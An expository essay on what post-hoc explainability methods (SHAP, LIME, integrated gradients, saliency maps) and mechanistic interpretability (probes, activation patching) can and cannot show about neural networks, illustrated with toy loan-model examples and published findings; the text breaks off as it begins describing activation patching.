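# What explainability and mechanistic interpretability methods can and cannot tell us about a model

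## The two families of methods and the questions put to them

Post-hoc explainability and mechanistic interpretability are two families of methods for understanding neural networks after training. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but not what the weights come to compute. They learn very little from reading the weights one at a time, because a large model has billions and few mean anything in isolation.

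A network takes an input x, which might be a row of figures about a loan applicant, the pixels of a chest X-ray or the words of a message to a chatbot, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) counts the input as layer zero, so that a⁽⁰⁾ = x. Every later layer l computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last layer returns the output y. The numbers between the input and the output are the activations. The output might be a probability of default from the loan model, a score for pneumonia from the X-ray classifier, or a probability for each possible next word from the chatbot.

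Someone with a trained network's weights can compute every activation for any input, but will then have many thousands of numbers without an explanation of the network's output. Explaining the network means relating its output to something people can follow, either parts of the input or intermediate steps that they can name and test.

### What each family does

Post-hoc explainability methods leave the trained model unchanged and explain its outputs mainly in terms of its inputs. They typically produce feature attributions, which score each input feature's contribution to an output. An input feature is one part of what the model receives, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. SHAP derives the scores from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and uses the coefficients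 as scores. Saliency maps mark the pixels to which an output is most sensitive. Several of these methods measure influence against a reference input, a neutral case such as a black image or an average applicant, because we can't say how much an applicant's income mattered without specifying what it might have been instead.

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation between a model's input and output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes its aim as explaining how trained networks work by uncovering their underlying mechanisms. Researchers test their claims by intervening on the model. They deliberately change an activation or a component and observe the effect on the output. In activation patching, for example, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another.

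Much of this work is a search for concepts. A concept, on the definition that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of the field, is a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across different inputs or contexts. "Striped" is one, and so is "this person is lying", though a concept need not have a name in any human language. An internal feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for some such property. (Papers in both families write plain "feature" for either the pixel or the pattern, which confuses newcomers and sometimes the authors.)

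If researchers know which concept they want, they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. They often evaluate it by AUC-ROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If they do not know what to look for, they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that reconstructs the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a particular behaviour.

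Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and explanations of either kind can lack it. A heat map over an X-ray may look sensible to a radiologist but misrepresent what the classifier computed.

### The dispute over the boundary

The researcher Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which were then meeting growing scepticism. The term has since spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four current uses in *Mechanistic?*. The narrowest requires a claim about causal mechanisms inside the network. A broader one covers any description of a model's internals. People also use the term for the work of a particular research community, and for interpretability research as a whole.

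Barez and colleagues use a fairly narrow definition with two criteria. The analysis must examine the model's internals (intermediate representations, individual components or learned parameters), and it must make causal claims backed by interventions. SHAP and saliency maps, in their ordinary use, fail the first criterion. A plain probe meets the first but not the second, and becomes mechanistic only when somebody alters the activations along the direction it has found and tests the effect on the model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also uses probing to show how blurred the line has become, since the technique is older than the term "mechanistic interpretability" and many now classify it as a mechanistic method.

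Others classify these methods differently. Many researchers treat mechanistic interpretability as a subfield of explainable AI, including Karimi (2026), who in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* counts it among the ways of finding out how a model turns inputs into outputs. *What's your Use Case?* treats mechanistic accounts as a frequent goal of post-hoc interpretability. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) class everything that researchers apply to a finished model as post-hoc, from feature attribution to sparse autoencoders and the analysis of internal computation. They contrast this with models whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow.

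There is also a technical reason not to overstate the divide. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution methods of every kind share the same few techniques. They change something and record the effect, compute a gradient (the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in some number), or fit a linear approximation. The methods differ mainly in whether they score input features, training examples or the network's components.

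Moshkovitz and colleagues are right that the term "post-hoc explainability" literally fits both families, since both are applied after training. The narrower, input-centred sense is still useful because it separates results about the input, such as pixels, from results about what happens between the input and the output. The two kinds of result support different conclusions, even when the same arithmetic produced both.

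### The questions

People who build, buy or regulate these models want to know a fairly small number of things.

- **Which parts of the input influenced an output?** A bank's model rejects a loan, and the applicant asks whether her income or her postcode counted against her.
- **Which internal steps produced the output?** A chatbot refuses a harmless question about paracetamol, and its developers want to find where in the network the refusal came from.
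- **Did the output depend on something missing from the input?** An X-ray classifier returns "healthy", perhaps because nothing in the image resembles fluid on the lungs. A case where a unit or output responds because a concept is missing is an encoded absence, and *What is Missing?* (2026) proves by construction that networks can contain such units.
- **Why does the model fail on particular inputs?** The same classifier keeps overlooking pneumonia in patients with pacemakers.
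- **Will its behaviour get worse on unfamiliar inputs?** A second hospital, with different scanners and older patients, wants to install the classifier. Its images are out-of-distribution (OOD), which means that they differ systematically from those on which the developers trained or tested the model.
- **Does the model lack a concept altogether?** The bank would like to assure its regulator that nothing in the loan model stands for an applicant's ethnicity.

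Karimi gives an example of a related question, "Why are most successful applicants male?", which needs a different kind of study because it concerns the world that produced the data. The network's weights might reflect the pattern, but they do not contain its causes.

How far a method can go towards answering any of these depends on three distinctions.

### One output or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one output for one input, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. The SHAP scores for one rejected applicant are local. Income may have counted heavily in her case and hardly at all in the next applicant's. Averaging the scores of ten thousand applicants gives a useful summary of those applicants, but it does not show how the model treats an applicant unlike any of them.

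Barez and colleagues divide work on circuits the same way, separating finding the circuit behind a whole capability from tracing the internal features that led to the answer on one query. Researchers define the capability by a dataset of queries that exercise it, and a circuit for that capability counts as a success if it recovers the model's performance on the dataset. "The whole capability" therefore means the capability as the dataset samples it.

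*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares the computational complexity of local and global explanations. It includes situations where the local explanation is harder to compute, where the global one is, and where they are equally hard, so the global version of a question is not always the harder one.

### Correlation and cause

Suppose a probe uses a layer's activations h to predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Then p(y | h) ≠ p(y), meaning that the probability of refusal (y) given those activations differs from its overall probability. According to Joshi and colleagues, who use refusal as their worked example, this shows only that refusal is decodable from the layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept, such as "mentions a weapon", that affects both h and the refusal by separate routes.

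A researcher can go further by overwriting h with a chosen value h̃, leaving the rest of the computation alone, and comparing p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" marks a value set from outside. If refusals become more or less frequent, the layer has a causal effect on refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that this result does not justify claiming that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). A third kind of claim concerns a single past event, such as which change in the activations would have made the model refuse the prompt where the jailbreak worked. The answer holds for that run, and extending it to other inputs requires an additional model of how the parts depend on one another. Joshi and colleagues arrange the three kinds of claim on a ladder taken from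 the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence for a claim on one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

Post-hoc explainability includes some causal methods, and mechanistic interpretability includes some that are only correlational. Covering part of an X-ray with a grey square and recording the change in the model's score is an intervention on the input, and Zhang and colleagues class it as the same technique as intervening on the model's components. A probe uses the model's internal activations but gives only a correlation. The kind of evidence a method provides depends on what the researcher changed and what they then measured.

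### "There is a case where" and "there is no case where"

A single misclassified X-ray shows that a classifier can fail, but showing that it never fails requires testing every possible X-ray or finding an argument that covers all of them. According to *Testing System Intelligence* (2023), exhaustive testing from outside is possible only for systems that have no memory and a finite set of inputs. An image classifier meets both conditions in theory, but there are too many inputs to test in practice. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ different values, a number with more than 120,000 digits.

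A question about a single output is comparatively easy to answer because the researcher has the input, the run is finite, and she can repeat it as often as she likes with one thing changed.

For unfamiliar inputs, random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If 3,000 randomly drawn X-rays produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). This bound applies only to images from the source that was sampled. It does not cover the second hospital, whose scanners may produce exactly the images the classifier gets wrong, and before installation there may be few or no images from that hospital to test.

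Behavioural tests also cannot show that a model lacks a capability. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs in a program but never establish that it has none. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) extends the point to behaviours in general by stating that even infinitely many tests can show only that a behaviour occurs, not that it does not. A tester can therefore confirm that a chatbot can translate Welsh, but not that it cannot. Barez and colleagues hold the same view of behavioural tests, and they list checking for the absence of a capability among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed.

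Access to the internals can sometimes reduce the asymmetry a good deal. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) compares sampling random inputs with querying the weights as ways to find out whether a network ever returns anything other than zero. In some settings, querying the weights succeeds where sampling fails badly. In an extreme case, where the inputs are strings of 40 zeros and ones and exactly one string produces a nonzero output, random sampling has to find one input among about a trillion.

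Mathematical proof can also settle some "no case" claims, provided they can be stated mathematically. One example is the claim that a slight change in brightness never alters the label on a given image. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that "recognises cats correctly" can't be stated this way, because the task has no mathematical definition.

The same difficulty arises when searching for concepts inside the network. If a probe finds no trace of ethnicity in one layer of the loan model, ethnicity may still be represented in another layer, or in a pattern too complicated for that probe to read. Barez and colleagues warn that even a successful search may have found only one of several representations of the same concept. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent until we know the method's miss rate, the share of cases in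 which it fails to find something that is there.

### What the methods need and what they return

Barez and colleagues sort interpretability methods into four groups: behavioural tests, input attribution, concept-based methods and mechanistic methods. The methods an investigator can use depend on their access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe what is possible with queries alone, with gradients, with weights and activations, and with information from outside the model, such as its training data. The groups are listed below by the access they require, with data attribution added from the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

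| Methods | What they need | What they return |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) | Queries only | Outputs on chosen inputs; a score or a failing case |
| Feature attribution by perturbation (SHAP, LIME) | Queries; often a reference input | A score per input feature, usually for one output |
| Feature attribution by gradient (saliency maps) | Gradients | A score per input feature, often as a heat map |
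| Probes and similar concept-based methods | Activations; labelled examples of the concept | A classifier for the concept, with its accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations from a great many inputs | A dictionary of internal features |
| Activation patching and circuit analysis | Weights, and activations that the researcher can overwrite | The effect of each component on the output; a circuit |
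| Data attribution | Training data, with gradients or retraining | A score per training example |

Few people outside the developer can use every method in the table. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the access each party typically has after an incident. The model's owner has the weights and the training data (white-box access). A company that deploys someone else's model has logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, but no internals (grey-box). An outside regulator has inputs, outputs and whatever behaviour is visible (black-box). Papers define these labels differently. In Casper and colleagues, "grey-box" can include some activations, so an audit needs to report more than the label for readers to know what access the auditors had. A regulator with black-box access can run the methods in the first two rows of the table and needs the developer's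 cooperation for the rest.

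## Which parts of the input influenced an output

Suppose a bank's model takes only two yes/no inputs: whether an applicant has a steady income (x₁) and a clean credit record (x₂). One version of the model, AND, approves the loan only if she has both. Another, OR, approves it if she has at least one.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
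| (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

Both versions approve an applicant with input (1,1), but if she lost her job, AND would reject her and OR would still approve her. Someone who asks which inputs influenced the decision probably wants to know this. Yet SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most common feature attribution methods, can give exactly the same scores for both versions.

### Shapley values and SHAP

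When Shapley values are the rule for scoring a model's inputs, the players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a reference input. Take (0,0), an applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record, as the reference. For any set S of input features, let f(S) be the output when the members of S keep the applicant's values and the others take the reference values. With M input features in total, the score of input feature i is

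φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the score is the average change in the output when i switches from its reference value to its actual value, over all the orders in which the input features could switch.

Two inputs can switch from 0 to 1 in two orders, each with weight ½. In the AND model, switching income first changes nothing because the credit record is still at 0, so f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 0. Switching it second gives f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1, so the average for income is 0.5. In the OR model, switching income first gives 1 − 0 = 1 and switching it second gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the average is again 0.5. The two inputs are interchangeable in both models, so the credit record also scores 0.5.

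*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on this rule. SHAP replaces the single reference with an average over data, so f(S) becomes E[f(z) | z_S], the expected output given only the values in S. The scores then add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, AND approves a quarter of them, which leaves 0.75 to divide, or 0.375 for each input. OR approves three quarters, which leaves 0.25 to divide, or 0.125 for each input. The two models now have different scores, but only because of the mix of applicants. If nearly everyone in the data had neither an income nor a clean record, all the scores would be about 0.5 again.

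An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of input features, more than a million sets for a table with 20 columns. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples the sets and fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares. It weights each set of size s by (M − 1) / [C(M,s) · s · (M − s)], where M is the number of features and C(M,s) is the number of sets of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must exactly match the model's average output and its output for the applicant.

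The conditional average is also hard to estimate, so people usually treat the input features as independent. Kernel SHAP then replaces the omitted features with values from other people in the data, regardless of the values it has kept, and may run the model on impossible inputs, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, count this independence assumption among the serious limits of both SHAP and LIME. They add that classifiers with similar accuracy on the same dataset can produce quite different feature rankings. This isn't necessarily a fault in the method, since two models can reach the same accuracy using different features.

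Respecting the correlations has a drawback too, because it can give credit to an input the model doesn't read. Suppose that x₂ always equals x₁, that half of all applicants have both, and that the model reads only x₁. Knowing x₂ is then as informative about the output as knowing x₁, so the true conditional average gives an applicant with both a score of 0.25 for each. The independence shortcut gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, which correctly reflects what the model reads but not the fact that x₂ also predicts its output.

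### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off (words deleted, patches greyed out) and queries the model on each. It then fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²)

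where D is the distance between the copy z and the original x, and σ sets how fast a copy's weight falls with distance. A cap on the number of nonzero coefficients keeps the explanation short. The coefficients are the scores, and the switched-off state does the work of a reference input. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for an image network.

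LIME's scores for AND and OR depend on its settings. If it fits a line with a constant term to the four possible input combinations and weights them equally, each input scores 0.5 in both models. If each missing input cuts a combination's weight tenfold, the scores become 0.91 in AND and 0.09 in OR, close to the actual effect of removing one input. Kernel SHAP can't produce these scores because its line must also match the model exactly at (0,0). If LIME's line has no constant term, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' formula, equal weights yield 0.33 in AND and 0.67 in OR, which reverses the order.

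Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that a list of present and absent patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They noted that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no linear explanation is faithful, although users can measure how poorly one fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the explanation introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

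### Integrated gradients

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate a defect in this method with the one-input function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns the input no influence, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

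Their remedy is to add up the gradients along a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

AND and OR need smooth versions before they have gradients, and the multilinear forms x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ match them on all four inputs. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), both inputs equal α. For AND, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the score for x₁ is ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5. For OR, the gradient is 1 − x₂, so the score is ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = 0.5. The scores for x₂ are the same by symmetry.

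Integrated gradients and Shapley values with the reference (0,0) must both give each input 0.5, for AND and for OR. Both methods satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), here 1 − 0 = 1. They also preserve symmetry, so interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores. The plain gradient's scores don't have to add up to 1. At (1,1), the gradient is 1 for each input in AND and 0 for each in OR, which matches the effect of removing one input. Sundararajan and colleagues set out to avoid such zeros, but here the zero correctly shows that removing one input doesn't change the output of OR.

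| Method | Score of each input in AND | Score of each input in OR |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when one input goes to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain gradient at (1,1) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values, reference (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, four equally common kinds of applicant | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| LIME with a constant term, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME with a constant term, tenfold lower weight per missing input | 0.91 | 0.09 |

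SHAP and integrated gradients can attribute the same output to different inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1,3), with the reference (0,0), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the reference to the input. Shapley values attribute half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". They prefer integrated gradients, their own method, partly because it takes less computation. It needs between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations, whereas exact Shapley values average over every ordering of the inputs, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orderings. They also suspect that the mixtures of input and reference that Shapley values require may be unlike the network's training data.

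Integrated gradients scores depend heavily on the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word) for text. They advise checking that the model's output for the reference is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output being explained. But with a black reference, any black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and always scores zero. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray, so a black reference gives little credit to the pixels that a radiologist would cite for "no fluid". This is one of several difficulties with explaining outputs that depend on something being absent.

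### The impossibility theorem

The matching scores for the toy models AND and OR are one example of a general problem, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). They study how a model behaves near a given input, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise a particular applicant's chance of a loan.

A single input, income, is enough to show how the proof works. Its value is 1 for the applicant and 0 for the reference. Two models both return 0.3 at the reference and 0.8 at the applicant, but around the applicant, the first model's output rises with income and the second's falls. Completeness fixes the score at 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for both, so a positive score doesn't imply that more income would raise the output. Changing the first model only near the reference, so that it returns 0.8 there as well,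 reduces its score to zero, although extra income would help the applicant exactly as much as before.

The theorem requires the attribution method to satisfy completeness, now with E[f(X)], the average output over the reference data, in place of the output at a single reference. The method must also be linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions that each use one input, each input's score must equal the score it would get from its own function alone. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the same name for an axiom about adding whole networks together.) SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the input varies continuously and that some of the reference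 data lies outside the neighbourhood in question. AND and OR illustrate the theorem but are not instances of it, because their inputs take only two values.

Under these conditions, for any local behaviour and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and receives that number as its score. A user who wants to tell "rises with income" from "falls with income" has to apply some rule to the scores. Call the rule's worst-case success rate on rising models its specificity, and its worst-case success rate on falling models its sensitivity. The theorem states that

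specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both and so reaches this limit. No rule that uses only the scores can do better.

The theorem describes the worst case, and a trained network is not an arbitrary member of its class. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training might rule out the worst-case models, and they looked for evidence that it does. In their theoretical analysis, they considered models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, which are too simple for the theorem to cover. For certain reference data, the sign of the score still gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

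They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one input feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. These measurements showed whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on these two questions in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tables but not all. On images, every method was close to guessing. The table results are more informative, because the image experiments treated single pixels as input features and people usually read a heat map by region.

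Users do draw conclusions that the theorem shows are unjustified. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

### Asking the model directly

Despite the theorem, users can still find the effect of changing an input in several cases. For a linear model, SHAP with independent inputs gives φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), so the user can recover the weight wᵢ and calculate the effect of any change to xᵢ. For any smooth model, the plain gradient reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change to the input. For a larger change, the user can run the model again on the changed input; for example, the single query f(0,1) distinguishes AND from OR.

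Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many queries a user needs to find out whether an output is sensitive to an input feature. Suppose that the output never changes faster than L times the change in the input, that the input feature can move by up to δ, and that a change in the output of ε or more counts as sensitivity. A test that queries n random points never raises a false alarm and detects sensitivity with probability of at least

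1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect it with a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of input features that move together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, with the other values unchanged, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. That is feasible for most classifiers, but testing every pixel at once this way is not. A direct query also needs a specific question, and people often use an attribution map because they do not yet know what to ask.

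### Do the scores depend on what the model learned?

A more basic requirement is that an attribution should reflect the trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, working from the output layer towards the input. This took 17 steps for the largest network, the image classifier Inception v3. After each step they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned.

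The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, hardly changed, and neither did those from its combination with GradCAM. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation's maps still picked out most of a handwritten digit, much as an edge detector, which uses no model, would.

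With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores stayed similar. But when the ranking took the signs of the scores into account, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately. Both findings follow from the formula, which for a linear model gives a pixel the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). With random weights, the map is therefore a noisy copy of the image, and a white digit on a black background still looks like a digit. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a rank correlation close to zero for integrated gradients as soon as the last layer is randomized. The scores therefore depend on the model, but a person looking at the map may not be able to tell.

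The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but it can't show that a method is faithful. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore concludes too much when it applies the test to a new image classifier and takes the low correlation after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases where probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses, as well as saliency maps, gave plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a study in which a brain scan of a dead fish showed apparent responses to photographs.

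### When methods give conflicting scores

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They expected the methods to pick out the same top five or ten input features, in the same order and with the same signs, but not to give the same numerical values.

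Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They applied six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) to models trained on two tables, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. One table described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven input features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods appeared to agree more when compared by the overlap between their top five features, but that overlap could not have fallen below 60%, because any two sets of five drawn from seven share at least three members.

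On the news articles, where each word is an input feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On the photographs, rank correlations ranged from 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same large patches, to 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

On the tables, plain gradients matched SmoothGrad and integrated gradients matched gradient times input, but methods from different pairs conflicted strongly. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad estimate how the output responds to a small change in the input. Integrated gradients divides the difference between the output and a reference output among the input features, and gradient times input roughly approximates this calculation with the reference input at zero. The AND and OR examples showed that these two quantities can differ widely, so at least some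 of the conflict in the study reflects different measurements rather than errors.

Practitioners have no established way to decide what to do when explanation methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give similar scores. Practitioners would then not have to choose, but similar scores are not evidence that the explanations are faithful. For example, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree perfectly on AND and OR, but neither shows what would happen if the applicant lost her job.

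### Attribution for language models

For a language model, the input features are usually tokens (words or pieces of words), and it is hard to say what a prompt with one token "off" looks like. Deleting a word may leave an ungrammatical sentence, and an all-zero embedding does not match any word in the model's training data. If the output changes, the cause could be the missing information or the unusual input.

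Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has tried to solve this during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes the company's model Steerling-8B. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in a text, from none to all, with a mask token, and the model has to reconstruct the originals. It therefore learns that a mask token means no information at that position. When a user masks part of a prompt to measure its influence, the model receives the kind of input it was trained on. Computing Shapley values requires such inputs, with arbitrary subsets of the prompt missing.

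This is the company's account of its own product, and the approach has drawbacks. Madsen and colleagues put Steerling-8B within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The approach also doesn't help explain the many chatbots that other companies have trained in the ordinary way. And a better reference removes only one of the two difficulties, because any complete and symmetric method would still give each of two words half the credit, whether the output depended on them as AND does or as OR does.

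### Matching the question to the method

The best defence of these methods is that they measure what their inventors said they would. Sundararajan and colleagues justify completeness with the example of a model that sets insurance premiums. If the reference customer pays £400 and this customer pays £600, the scores should add up to the extra £200, because they are meant to itemise it. Their method corresponds to a rule that economists use to divide the cost of a shared project. Seen as shares of credit, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are sensible for both AND and OR, since the two inputs have equal roles. It is a mistake, though, to read a share of the credit as a prediction of what would happen without that input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of error "estimand/claim mismatch", meaning that the quantity the researcher measured is not the one the claim is about.

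LIME also has successes that fit this defence. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME suited this task because the question was how removing words affected the score, and LIME tests this directly by deleting words and recording the result.

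Users can often also choose a reference that fits their question. If the applicant wants to know about her income, the right comparison is (0,1), someone who differs from her only in income. With this reference, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give income a score of 1 in AND and 0 in OR. Bilodeau and colleagues accept much of this, and conclude that users should define the task precisely before they choose a method.

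The defence has practical limits. With the reference (0,1), the score for income is f(1,1) − f(0,1), which can be computed by running the model twice, without an attribution method. When the reference differs from the input in many features, Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know in advance whether a method will suit the task, unless one has strong prior knowledge about the model and the data. The defence also assumes that the developer is honest, but Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated to make a biased model look fair.

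Attribution scores remain useful for dividing a numerical output among the input features and for suggesting which features to test. They are a poor basis for advising a rejected applicant. The bank can find out whether another £5,000 a year would have changed the decision by adding it to the income on her form and running the model again, as long as it also updates any columns that depend on income, such as her debt-to-income ratio.

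## Which internal steps produced an output

Running the loan model again on a changed form shows whether the decision changes, but not how the network reached it. To learn how, researchers study the activations between the input and the output. They can show fairly easily that a layer contains some piece of information. Showing that the output depended on that information is harder, and explaining the whole chain of steps behind one output is much harder.

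### Reading information out with a probe

A linear probe for a yes/no concept computes

p(concept | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w holds one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Researchers run the model on labelled inputs, record h for each one, and fit w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay as they were. If the probe then predicts the labels of new inputs, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the concept. Barez and colleagues write that this line of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and even sentence length in the layers of language models.

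A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe predicts. For example, a version of the loan model could have two internal units, where unit A copies the income input x₁, unit B copies the credit record x₂, and the output is A. A probe on these units will predict the credit record perfectly because B is a copy of it, but changing the credit record can't change the decision. The same probe would do equally well on the AND model, whose output does depend on B. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to change B and check whether the output changes.

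### Patching an activation

Activation patching tests whether the output depends on a component. A researcher runs the model on a clean input, which produces the behaviour she is studying, and on a corrupted input, which doesn't. She then repeats one run with a single activation copied in from the other.

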